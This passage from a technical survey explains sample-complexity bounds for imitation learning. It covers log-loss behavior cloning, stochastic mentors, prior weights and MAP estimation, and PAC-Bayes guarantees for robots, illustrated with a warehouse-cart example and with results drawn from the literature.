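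Another difficulty is that training a neural network rarely reaches the exact minimum, so it may not find the best policy in a large class. If an apprentice that counts errors stops at an average error rate of ε_opt per step, its loss can reach order RH·ε_opt. If an apprentice that uses log loss stops within ε_opt of the minimum, the extra loss is only of order R·ε_opt. Foster and colleagues count this in favour of log loss, but part of the difference arises because their error count is an average over steps, while their log loss is a sum over the episode. If we measure the shortfall per step for both, both bounds contain the factor H. A language model with a fixed shortfall per token therefore has a weaker guarantee on longer texts.

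### Why some dependence on reward range remains

Foster and colleagues prove that no method can remove the factor of H that remains when every step gives a reward. Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. The apprentice starts in the rare state with a probability of order 1/n, otherwise in the common one, and stays there for the whole episode. The two possible mentors act differently only in the rare state. The apprentice earns reward only by taking the mentor's action in that state, at 1 per step.

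The probability that none of the n episodes starts in the rare state doesn't shrink as n grows. When none does, the apprentice has to guess which mentor it is imitating. A wrong guess adds H to the gap in every episode that starts in that state. The expected gap is therefore at least a constant times H/n, even though the class contains only two policies and each uses the same rule at every step.

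Being able to ask the mentor doesn't help. The apprentice can't steer towards the rare state, so in an ordinary episode it can ask only about the common state, where both mentors give the same answer. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help either, and neither does the fact that a wrong action loses only one step's reward. Foster and colleagues obtain nearly the same limit when the apprentice can watch any number of episodes and the limit counts only those in which it asks a question. They conclude that asking can't improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class at once. It can still help for particular classes, including those with a separate rule for each step.

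The same construction gives a lower bound for the cart. In this case, 99 of the 100 squares are rare starting points with probability 1/(n + 1) each, and the cart stays on its starting square. The right action for each square is drawn at random from the four, and the apprentice earns a reward of 1 each time it takes that action. On average, at least a fraction 99/(e(n + 1)) of episodes start on a square that does not appear in the demonstrations. On such a square, the apprentice guesses wrong three times out of four, and a wrong guess loses all 50 units of reward. Reducing the average gap to 5 therefore requires at least 270 demonstrations with any method.

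A symmetry argument gives an upper bound on the average gap. Among the n demonstrations and one new episode by the mentor, at most one episode can be the only one to visit a given square, so at most 100 of the n + 1 episodes contain a square that no other episode visits. All the episodes have the same distribution, so the new one contains such a square with probability at most 100/(n + 1). The apprentice loses at most 50 if it does and nothing otherwise, so 999 demonstrations are enough for an average gap of 5. In the worst case, the apprentice thus needs between 270 and 1,000 demonstrations if the mentor is known to use one rule throughout, compared with 6,400 to 9,400 if the mentor may change its rule at every step.

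### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks whose length they could vary, with a neural network as the mentor in each. They recorded n episodes of H steps and trained a randomly initialized apprentice with the same architecture as the mentor, so that the apprentice's policy class contained the mentor's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the mentor's average total was at most 1 at every length. With this scaling, the theory gives the same guarantee for 500 steps as for 50, if the mentor's policy is no harder to learn at greater lengths.

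In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. The state consists of 17 numbers and the action of six. The mentor was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers made deterministic by always using its average action. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the mentor was an existing network that uses the screen image to choose one of nine actions. Each task used the same mentor for every episode length. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the value gap for a given number of demonstrations stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suggest that this is because longer episodes contain more data, since a 500-step demonstration has ten times as many examples of the mentor's actions as a 50-step one.

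The theorem does not fully cover Walker2d. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the guarantee becomes vacuous for deterministic mentors with continuous actions, because an apprentice will almost never reproduce a real-valued action exactly. The good result on Walker2d must therefore depend partly on the walker's tolerance of small errors.

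In the car task, a car on a grid of lanes moves forward one row per step and can stay in its lane or move left or right. It sees a limited number of rows ahead and earns a reward of 1 if it avoids the obstacles and reaches its goal. Here the value gap rose slightly with episode length.

The error rose much more clearly in bracket completion. The apprentice, a small GPT-2-style transformer, received a string of three kinds of brackets and had to close every open one in the right order, using exactly H symbols. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The network used the same weights at every position, so parameter sharing alone did not keep the error from growing.

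Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the mentor's policy. Longer completions require a more complex rule, so the class that contains the mentor has to grow with H, and the bound grows with it. To check this, they multiplied together the norms of the mentor's weight matrices, a common stand-in for a network's complexity. The logarithm of this product rose with length in bracket completion and much less in the car task, matching the pattern in the errors. This evidence is indirect because it shows that the two quantities rise together, but not how much of the extra error the added complexity accounts for. It does show that the theorem doesn't guarantee that long tasks are as easy as short ones, since many real tasks involve more kinds of situation as they get longer.

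They also checked whether the Hellinger distance predicts reward in practice. During one training run on 500 Walker2d demonstrations of 500 steps each, the estimated distance and the log loss on held-out demonstrations both fell as the apprentice's reward rose. When they trained with squared error instead, networks with nearly the same held-out error sometimes earned quite different rewards, though the Hellinger distance still predicted reward well. The choice of loss had little effect on final performance in Walker2d and the car task. In BeamRider, training with squared error failed even with 500 demonstrations, and the researchers suspect a numerical or tuning problem.

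### Refinements and limits since 2024

The choice of distance matters a great deal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Demonstration-Regularized RL* used for its guarantee, is more familiar than the Hellinger distance, but it can grow with episode length even when the policy class is simple. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) construct a class of sequence models with a single parameter. For any method that picks a model from this class, there is some source of data for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter.

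The divergence is so sensitive because it heavily penalises rare omissions. Suppose a mentor turns back in one episode out of 1,000 and none of the demonstrations shows it. Maximum likelihood then gives turning back a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. The squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.001, and it measures the harm better. Chen and colleagues propose to measure how often the mentor gives a response that is at least N times less likely under the model than under the mentor. This quantity determines how well a model performs when it can make about N attempts and keep the best. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the new measure did not depend on length.

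Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, apply the whole-episode argument to an apprentice that learned in one environment and has to act in another, like a cart trained on a dry floor and sent to a wet one. The apprentice has complete demonstrations from the old environment but only the states the mentor passed through from the new one, and it may stop when unsure. It picks a policy that matches all the demonstrations, and a small set of others that match them equally well, then stops as soon as one of these disagrees with the policy it picked.

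A few such checking policies are enough, again because of symmetry. If K of them and the mentor's policy all came from the same distribution, the probability that the mentor's would be the first to disagree is at most 1/(K + 1), however long the episode. When the total cost of an episode is bounded, the method needs on the order of log|Π|/ε² recordings. In the analysis, applying an existing one-step method separately at each step of an H-step task takes H² times as many, or 2,500 times as many for 50 steps.

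Other work examines the assumption that the apprentice has a manageable policy class containing the mentor's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, accept that asking the mentor has no advantage when this assumption holds, and look for benefits when the apprentice can't represent the mentor's policy. For such cases, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that the error of next-token prediction does grow with episode length. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) replaces the assumption about the policy class with one about the structure of the environment.

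A class that contains the mentor may still be too large for the bound to be useful. Joshi and colleagues consider an apprentice that knows only a short list of possible reward functions, each of which marks some answers to each question as correct. Even a short list can allow infinitely many policies, because a mentor may divide its probability among several correct answers in any way. If the apprentice maximises likelihood over all these policies, the demonstrations determine how it answers the questions it has seen but not new ones, so it can fail on new ones although every demonstrated answer is correct.

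The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's recorded actions, including slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to match a mentor's intended policy when a random action replaces the intended one with probability η at each step. It proves that in the worst case an apprentice with only recordings needs about (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many demonstrations, even if it knows exactly how the noise works. For a task of 50 steps, this factor is about 240 when η is 10% and about 110,000 when η is 20%. Only one recording in 200 has no replaced actions at the lower rate, and only one in 70,000 at the higher.

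## Mentors who choose at random

Suppose the cart's first move decides the whole episode. One branch of the warehouse gives a total reward of 50, the other gives nothing, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The apprentice doesn't know which branch gives the reward, so it takes each as often as the mentor did in the demonstrations. After 100 demonstrations, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so the apprentice's value typically differs from the mentor's by about 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. The expected difference is zero, because the apprentice is as likely to take the rewarding branch too often as too rarely.

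This error comes from estimating a probability, not from unseen states, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Keeping the gap below 5 with 95% probability takes about 68 demonstrations, while keeping it below 0.5 takes about 6,800. With a deterministic mentor, a target ten times as strict takes only about ten times as many demonstrations.

### The part of the randomness that matters

Not all of a mentor's randomness causes this trouble. To measure the part that does, Foster and colleagues compare each action the mentor takes with the mentor's average choice in the same state. Let Q_h(x, a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the cart takes action a in state x and the mentor makes all later choices. Let V_h(x) be the average of Q_h(x, a) over the mentor's own choice of a. The mentor's variance is

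σ² = E[(V₁(x₁) − Q₁(x₁, a₁))² + … + (V_H(x_H) − Q_H(x_H, a_H))²],

where the expectation is over the mentor's episodes. In the two-branch task, V is 25 at the first step and Q is either 50 or 0, so σ² = 25² = 625. If the mentor tosses a coin between two equally good routes round a pillar, Q equals V on both routes and σ² is zero. It is also zero for any deterministic mentor, and for any optimal one, because an optimal mentor can randomise only among equally good actions.

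For log-loss cloning with the mentor's policy in the class, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

value gap ≤ √(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R · log n · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

When σ² is zero, only the term with R remains, which is the bound for deterministic mentors with an extra factor of log n.

Counting disagreements doesn't work for random mentors, so the proof uses G, the sum of V_h(x_h) − Q_h(x_h, a_h) over an episode. The value gap equals the average of G over the apprentice's episodes. Over the mentor's episodes, G averages zero and has a mean square of σ², because each random choice has an average effect of zero whatever happened before it. A general inequality then bounds the difference between the two averages using the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of episodes and the mean square of G under each.

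The difficulty is that G might be very large in the apprentice's episodes. Foster and colleagues show that in the mentor's episodes the running total rarely exceeds R by more than a logarithmic factor. They stop counting when it does, which introduces the log n.

The variance σ² has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The total reward varies between the mentor's episodes because of the start, the environment and the mentor's choices. These contributions add up to the variance of the total reward, and σ² includes only the mentor's choices. It is therefore at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most R². (For a total between 0 and R, the variance can't in fact exceed R²/4, or 625 for the cart, so the two-branch task is as bad as possible.)

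If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the bound depends on episode length only through log|Π|. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound is of order H√(log|Π|/n). The number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap then grows as H², even when the mentor uses the same rule at every step, but only linearly in H if that mentor is deterministic.

The dependence on H improves when no single action changes the outcome by much. Let μ̃ be the largest absolute difference between V_h(x) and Q_h(x, a) over all states, steps and actions. Each step adds at most μ̃² to the variance, so σ² ≤ μ̃²H. If μ̃ stays constant as episodes get longer, the number of demonstrations is of order H·log|Π|/ε². μ̃ is large if any action is much better or much worse than the mentor's, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether counting only the worse actions would be enough.

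The table shows how many demonstrations are needed to bring the σ² term down to 5, using the constants in the theorems. It assumes a policy class that includes random policies and is as large as the cart's earlier class (log|Π| = 139). The term with R adds to these figures, but its constant is not specified.

| The mentor's coin tosses | σ² at 50 steps | Demonstrations, 50 steps | Demonstrations, 100 steps |
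|---|---|---|---|
| Between equally good routes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One per step, each for a reward of 1 | 12.5 | 850 | 1,700 |
| One per ten steps, each for a reward of 10 | 125 | 8,500 | 17,000 |
| One per episode, for the whole reward | 625 | 42,500 | 170,000 |

The two-branch task needed only 68 demonstrations because the apprentice had a single probability to estimate. The last row lists 42,500 demonstrations because that figure accounts for 4¹⁰⁰ candidate policies.

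### Two mentors that are hard to tell apart

To prove that the σ² term is unavoidable, Foster and colleagues construct an environment with three states and two candidate mentors. They divide the episode into blocks of K steps. At the start of each block the mentor picks branch A or branch B, and the cart stays on that branch until the block ends. One candidate picks A with probability ½ + b and the other with probability ½ − b, for a small bias b.

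With one block per episode and b = 0.05, one mentor would pick A in about 55 of 100 demonstrations and the other in about 45. An apprentice that uses this count to guess which mentor it saw is wrong about 16% of the time. In general, telling the mentors apart takes on the order of 1/b² choices, and n demonstrations contain nH/K choices. If b² is a small enough multiple of K/(nH), no method can tell the mentors apart reliably. Any frequency the apprentice then settles on is off by about b or more for at least one of them.

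This error need not matter if the apprentice knows which branch gives reward, because it can take that branch every time and do better than the mentor. The construction therefore has two possible reward functions, one giving 1 per step on branch A and the other giving 1 per step on branch B, and the demonstrations look the same under both. An apprentice that takes A too often loses reward if B is the rewarded branch, and one that takes A too rarely loses reward if A is. The loss is of order bH, or √(HK/n). Since σ² is at most HK in this environment, a suitable K gives a loss of order √(σ²/n) for any σ² between H and H². Every method loses this much with probability at least one eighth on at least one of the four combinations of mentor and reward, even if it can ask the mentor questions.

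The proof depends on these mentors earning only about half of the available reward. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes that the 1/√n rate is unavoidable if the mentor may be suboptimal. In a single-step task, σ² is at most R times the mentor's shortfall from the optimum, so a nearly optimal mentor causes little of this error. Joshi and colleagues give a bound for single-step cloning that uses this shortfall in place of σ².

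### A faster rate on average

Four years earlier, Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a bound that seems to contradict this one. Their apprentice, MIMIC-EMP, copies the mentor's observed action frequencies and picks an action uniformly at random where it has no demonstrations. Its expected value gap is at most of order SH²·log n/n, even when the mentor is random and suboptimal.

Showing that the apprentice's action probabilities approach the mentor's isn't enough to prove this rate, because even with a single state, the distance between the two shrinks only like √(A/n), where A is the number of actions. The proof in the supplement to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* instead draws the mentor's actions in advance, making an endless list from the mentor's policy for each state and step. The first demonstration to reach that state at that step uses the first action on the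 list, the second uses the next, and so on. The resulting demonstrations have exactly the same distribution as if the mentor had chosen each action on reaching the state.

An ideal policy would always take the first action on each list, even on lists that no demonstration reached. It would use each list at most once in an episode, so its value, averaged over all possible lists, would equal the mentor's. A second policy takes the first action wherever a demonstration revealed it and guesses elsewhere. The recorded actions for any state and step are interchangeable, so on average this policy has the same value as MIMIC-EMP.

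The ideal policy and the guessing policy act identically until an episode reaches a state that no demonstration visited at that step. This happens with probability at most SH·ln n/n and loses at most H, which gives the bound. For the cart, the bound guarantees an average gap of 5 after about 671,000 demonstrations, compared with 18,400 under the similar bound for deterministic mentors. Some of that increase may come from the proof, because the known lower bound, of order SH²/n, has no logarithmic factor.

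The two results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues bound an average over all the sets of demonstrations the apprentice might have received, while Foster and colleagues' lower bound concerns a single set. In the two-branch task, MIMIC-EMP has an expected gap of exactly zero because its shortfalls and gains cancel on average. But with a single set of 100 demonstrations, it has about a one-in-six chance of falling short of the mentor by 2.5 or more, and about the same chance of beating the mentor by that much.

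When the mentor is deterministic, the apprentice loses reward only through states that the demonstrations never visited. The bound on that loss is never negative, so a small average means that large losses are rare. A small average doesn't guarantee this when the mentor chooses at random.

Running the apprentice for longer doesn't make the errors cancel either. A cart that has learned to take the rewarded branch 45% of the time will do so in every later episode. The average guarantee suits someone who trains many carts on separate sets of demonstrations and cares about their combined reward. Sample complexity concerns a single apprentice, so the 1/√n rate applies.

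Foster and colleagues also doubt that the faster average rate extends to general policy classes. The proof relies on an unbiased estimate of the mentor's policy, and counting gives an apprentice such an estimate only when there are few enough states and actions. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise treats the rate as specific to finite state spaces.

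### When the apprentice need not copy the randomness

If all of the mentor's choices are equally good, an apprentice gains nothing by learning how often the mentor makes each one. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task with N possible first actions, in which the mentor picks at random from a hidden half of them. Each action in that half leads to a full reward. An apprentice restricted to policies that also choose evenly at random from half of the actions needs on the order of N demonstrations to identify the mentor's half. Without the restriction, one demonstration would be enough, because the apprentice could repeat the recorded first action in every episode. They expect that such shortcuts would also fail in a more complicated example.

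Repeating one recorded choice is risky when the choices differ in value. Always taking the mentor's most frequent action can also fail. In the two-branch task, if the mentor takes the rewarded branch in 49% of episodes, the mentor's average reward is 24.5, but the apprentice always takes the other branch and gets no reward.

The most frequent action is the right one to learn if the mentor's other actions are slips. Sriraman and colleagues give a condition for this to work when the mentor's intended policy is deterministic. Suppose a slip replaces the intended action with probability η, and no single action accounts for more than a fraction ρ of the slips. The mentor then takes the intended action with probability at least 1 − η and any other action with probability at most ηρ, so the intended action is the most common whenever η(1 + ρ) < 1. For example, if no direction accounts for more than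 half of the cart's slips, the condition holds as long as fewer than two thirds of its moves are slips. Without an assumption like this, the apprentice may be unable to tell slips from deliberate choices, however many demonstrations it has.

In one experiment, the mentor was a small language model solving school mathematics problems. At its normal level of randomness, it solved about 60% of the test problems. When the researchers raised its temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 1 to 4, neither the mentor nor an apprentice cloned from those answers solved any. A higher temperature makes the mentor's word probabilities more equal but doesn't change their order. An apprentice did solve some problems when it wrote its own solutions, always picking its most probable word, and learned from the mentor's probabilities as it went.

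An apprentice that can give several answers may not need to know how often the mentor gives each answer. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies single-step tasks in which the apprentice knows a list of N possible reward functions but not which is the true one. The apprentice gives k answers and is scored on the best of them. In the paper's example, one of two answers is correct, and the mentor gives it with probability ½ + 2ε, which is 52% for ε = 0.01. At that rate, an apprentice allowed one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the correct answer with 95% confidence. An apprentice allowed two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both.

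They prove that this advantage is general. With one answer and an arbitrary mentor, the number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε² in the worst case, and the part responsible is proportional to the mentor's shortfall from the optimum. With two or more answers, it grows like 1/ε however poor the mentor is. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient number is

n ≥ (3·ln N / ln k + 3·ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε.

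With 1,000 possible reward functions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,000 demonstrations if the apprentice gives two answers and 1,900 if it gives ten. The comparison favours the apprentice, since the mentor gives only one answer. Allowing several answers suits tasks such as programming, where a user can test several candidate programs and keep the best, but not a cart that must take one branch.

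## Prior weights on candidate policies

Every bound so far grows with log|Π|, so the simplest way to use prior knowledge is to shrink the policy class. Suppose the apprentice knows that the right direction for the cart depends only on which of 10 groups a square belongs to, such as the loading bay or the aisle beside the chargers. A policy then consists of 10 choices among four directions instead of 100. There are 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million, and log|Π| falls from 139 to 13.9. The bound of Foster and colleagues for deterministic mentors now requires

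n ≥ 8 × 50 × 17.6 / 5 ≈ 1,400 demonstrations,

down from 11,400.

Fewer demonstrations are needed because one visit to any square in the loading bay shows what to do in all of them. The symmetry argument for unseen squares also applies to groups. With the groups, 99 demonstrations are enough for an average gap of 5, compared with 999 without them.

The useful knowledge is the map from squares to groups. Knowing only that some set of 10 groups exists doesn't help, since any policy with four actions already divides the squares into at most four groups, one for each action. An apprentice that has narrowed the map to 1,000 possibilities has up to 1,000 times as many policies to consider as one that knows the map. This adds up to ln 1,000, or 6.9, to log|Π| and up to about 550 to the number of demonstrations.

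### Replacing the list with weights

Prior knowledge is often less definite than this. An apprentice may think the mentor probably keeps to the right of the pillar. It can express this through the prior weights w(π), which are positive and add up to one. The number of policies can then be infinite. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an apprentice that asks the mentor for help when its leading candidates disagree. As an example with infinitely many policies, the paper weights every computable policy in proportion to 2^(−program length).

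Suppose the apprentice picks the policy that maximises

log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions + 2 log w(π).

If w(π*) is the weight of the mentor's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 2 log(1/(w(π*)δ)) / n.

With equal weights, w(π*) is 1/|Π|, and this becomes the earlier bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof changes one step of the earlier argument. For a candidate π at squared distance D² from the mentor's policy, the square root of the likelihood ratio over all n demonstrations again has an average of at most e^(−nD²/2). The apprentice prefers π to π* only if

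likelihood ratio × (w(π)/w(π*))² ≥ 1,

which means that the square root of the likelihood ratio is at least w(π*)/w(π). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

(w(π)/w(π*)) · e^(−nD²/2).

If D² is larger than the bound, the exponential is below w(π*)δ, so the whole expression is below w(π)δ. The sum over all such candidates is less than δ, because the weights add up to at most one. Each candidate's share of the failure probability is now proportional to its weight, whereas the earlier proof used the same share, δ/|Π|, for every candidate.

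The steps from distance to reward don't depend on how the apprentice chose its policy, so they carry over. For a deterministic mentor,

value gap ≤ 8R · log(1/(w(π*)δ)) / n,

and for a random mentor, log(1/(w(π*)δ)) replaces log(|Π|/δ) in the term with σ².

### Why the log weight is doubled

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood by prior weight, so the most probable policy after the demonstrations, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, maximises log-likelihood plus log w(π), without the factor of 2 on log w(π). The proof needs that factor because it applies Markov's inequality to the square root of the likelihood ratio. Without it, the weights are also under the square root, and the last step sums √w(π) instead of w(π). That sum can be very large or infinite, even though the weights add up to one.

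This is a real weakness of MAP. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (Zhang, 2006) shows it with an example that translates easily to imitation. A mentor chooses among a huge number of routes with equal probability. The apprentice gives this policy a prior weight of 1/4 and divides the remaining 3/4 equally among 2ⁿ decoys, where n is the number of demonstrations. Each decoy chooses with equal probability from a randomly drawn half of the routes. A given decoy's half contains all n demonstrated routes with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ decoys, at least one fits all the demonstrations with probability at least 39%.

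Such a decoy spreads its probability over half as many routes as the mentor's policy does, so the demonstrations are 2ⁿ times as probable under the decoy. Its likelihood times its weight is then three times that of the mentor's policy, so MAP picks the decoy. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is 0.59 however large n is, even though the mentor's policy had a prior weight of 1/4. If the log weight is doubled, MAP picks the mentor's policy once there are at least four demonstrations.

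Zhang credits the result for a multiplier of 2 to Andrew Barron and Jonathan Li, and extends it to any multiplier above 1. The guarantee weakens as the multiplier approaches 1. The constant in front of log(1/w(π*))/n is 2 for a multiplier of 2, but 11 for a multiplier of 1.1. MAP itself has a good guarantee if the weights fall quickly enough to keep a sum like Σ√w(π) small.

When all the candidates are deterministic, the multiplier makes no difference, because both rules pick the matching policy with the largest weight.

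An apprentice can also average over all the candidate policies instead of committing to one. This Bayes mixture weights each candidate's predictions in proportion to its prior weight times its likelihood. To imitate with the mixture, the apprentice can draw a candidate with those probabilities at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares mixtures with MAP for a learner that predicts a single endless sequence one symbol at a time. The mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model, while MAP's can be of order 1/w.

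In one of their examples, the true sequence consists entirely of ones. There are 1,000 equally weighted models. One predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts a switch to zeros at a different time. At every step, the best model that predicts a 1 and the best model that predicts a switch are equally good, so a learner that compares only these two gives each outcome a probability of one half. It does this 999 times, and its total squared error is about 500. The mixture's total is at most 6.9, because it takes into account that many surviving models predict a 1 while only one predicts a switch. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* proves a bound of ln(1/w) for mixtures that predict outputs from inputs, a setting closer to predicting actions from states.

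### What one bit of knowledge is worth

We can now put a price on prior knowledge. For the cart, the weighted bound requires

n ≥ 80 · log(1/w(π*)) + 240,

where the 240 comes from the required confidence of 95%. Each doubling of the weight on the mentor's policy, or one bit of correct knowledge, reduces the number by 80 × ln 2, or about 55. Equal weights on all 4¹⁰⁰ policies correspond to 200 bits of ignorance, since it takes two bits to specify one of four directions for each of 100 squares.

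For deterministic candidates, a more direct argument again gives a better constant. The apprentice picks the policy with the largest weight among those that match the demonstrations, so only candidates with at least the weight of the true policy π* can displace it. There are at most 1/w(π*) of these, because the weights add up to one. Eliminating the bad ones takes (R/ε) · log(1/(w(π*)δ)) demonstrations, and each bit of prior knowledge saves about seven demonstrations.

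| Prior knowledge | Bits of ignorance | Demonstrations, general bound | Demonstrations, deterministic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 200 | 11,300 | 1,420 |
| The 10 groups | 20 | 1,350 | 169 |
| Weight of 1/1,000 on the mentor's policy | 10 | 790 | 99 |
| Weight of 1/2 on the mentor's policy | 1 | 295 | 37 |

The first two figures for the general bound are slightly below the 11,400 and 1,400 given earlier because Foster and colleagues' version has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

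Prior knowledge saves more demonstrations when the mentor chooses at random. In the worst case for the cart, with σ² = 625, bringing the main term of the bound down to 5 took 42,500 demonstrations. A prior weight of 1/1,000 on the mentor's policy reduces this to about 2,970, and each bit of prior knowledge saves 208. The saving per bit also grows faster as the target becomes stricter, as does the number of demonstrations needed.

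A prior that favors short programs gives a better bound than equal weights on the cart's 4¹⁰⁰ policies only if some program shorter than 25 bytes describes what the mentor does. Equal weights give each policy 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is also the weight of a 25-byte program. A 100-byte program has 800 bits, so its weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ gives a worse bound. Program length also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criterion for choosing one.

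If the mentor's policy is drawn at random according to the weights, the average number of bits needed is the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses the entropy of a prior to bound how many questions an apprentice has to ask.

### When the prior is wrong

The weights add up to one, so raising some means lowering others. Zhang describes this as faster learning where the prior is large in exchange for slower learning where it is small. Suppose the apprentice starts with a guess at the mentor's direction in every square. A confident apprentice gives the guess a probability of 97% in each square and each other direction 1%. A cautious one gives the guess 70% and each other direction 10%. The weight of a policy is the product of these probabilities over the 100 squares. The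 table shows the number of demonstrations the general bound gives for different numbers of wrong guesses.

| Wrong guesses out of 100 | Equal weights | Cautious prior | Confident prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,300 | 3,560 | 1,580 |
| 10 | 11,300 | 4,650 | 4,140 |
| 30 | 11,300 | 7,760 | 11,500 |
| 75 | 11,300 | 14,800 | 27,900 |

The confident prior is best if its 97% is accurate. With 30 wrong guesses, it is slightly worse than no prior. With 75, as random guessing would produce, it needs about two and a half times as many demonstrations as no prior. The cautious prior still helps with up to 52 wrong guesses. A bad prior does limited damage because the bound depends on the true policy's weight only through its logarithm. Lowering that weight from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 550 demonstrations.

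The table overstates the harm for deterministic candidates. The apprentice picks only policies that match every demonstration, and about 1,420 demonstrations are enough for any such policy in the class, whatever its weight. A bad guess affects only the squares that no demonstration shows, where an apprentice without a prior would usually be wrong too.

With a random mentor, a bad prior can override what the demonstrations show. Suppose that, in the earlier task where the first move decides the whole reward, the mentor takes branch A in 70% of episodes and the only other candidate takes it in 30%. The apprentice gives the mentor's policy a prior weight of one in a million. Each demonstration of branch A multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7/3, and each demonstration of branch B divides it by 7/3. With the doubled log weight, the apprentice switches to the mentor's policy only when A leads by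 33 demonstrations. Reaching that lead with 95% probability takes about 120 demonstrations, compared with about 15 under equal weights. Until the apprentice switches, the value gap is 20 if A is the rewarded branch. The doubling protects against decoys, but it also makes a wrong prior harder to overturn, since MAP would need a lead of only 17.

If a policy has weight zero, no number of demonstrations can make the apprentice choose it, because the logarithm of its weight is minus infinity. This is equivalent to leaving the policy out of the class. If the policy is the mentor's, the class is misspecified and the guarantee no longer applies. The 10 groups are a prior that gives some policies weight zero. If the mentor makes an exception for just one square in the loading bay, the mentor's policy has weight zero.

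In case the groups are wrong, the apprentice can split the total weight equally between the policies that respect the groups and the full set of 4¹⁰⁰ policies. In either case, this adds at most one bit to the negative log weight of the mentor's policy. The bound is then about 1,400 demonstrations if the groups are right and 11,400 if they are wrong.

### PAC-Bayes certificates

The guarantees so far depend on w(π*), which the apprentice can't check because it doesn't know which policy is the mentor's. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by using the learned policy's measured performance. Unlike the other bounds, they require trial runs with a known cost.

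Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, apply such a bound to robots. Their robot learns a probability distribution P over policies and draws one from it for each task. It starts from a prior distribution P₀, fixed before the trials, and then tries out policies in N environments drawn independently from the same source. If the cost of a run is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

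expected cost in a new environment ≤ average cost in the trials + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the learned distribution differs from the prior. If P puts all its probability on one policy with prior weight w, the divergence is log(1/w), the same quantity as in the weighted bound. But here w is the weight of the policy the robot learned, so its designers can calculate it. A poor prior weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it.

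In this method, the prior comes from the demonstrations. The researchers train a neural network to imitate them, giving it a camera image and a short list of random numbers as input. Each setting of those numbers gives a different policy, such as grasping a mug at a different point on its rim. The prior is the standard normal distribution over these numbers. The robot then adjusts the distribution's means and variances in a fresh set of simulated environments, with the right-hand side of the bound as the training objective. In the mug task, this narrowed the grasps from all around the rim to roughly one place.

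The table gives the results with δ = 0.01. Its guarantees come from a slightly sharper version of the formula. The simple version could not guarantee 93% success from 500 trials, because its square-root term is at least 9 percentage points even if P equals P₀.

| Task | Demonstrations | Trial environments | Success after cloning alone | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated environments |
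|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 300 | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 300 | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 300 | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Indoor navigation | 200 | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

The guarantees are five to seven percentage points below the observed success rates, much closer than the bounds for the cart. Adding environments mainly tightened the guarantees. In the hard pushing task, going from 500 to 2,000 environments raised the guarantee from 75.4% to 81.0%, while actual success rose only from 86.3% to 86.4%.

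The certificate covers only environments from the same source as the trials. A real robot arm using the policies trained in simulation grasped 74 of 75 mugs. In the easy pushing task, it succeeded in 80%, 87% and 93% of attempts across three sets of 15, so two of the three rates were below the guaranteed 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulator and the real arm caused the shortfall. Chance could also explain it, since 39 successes in 45 attempts is only one short of the guaranteed rate.

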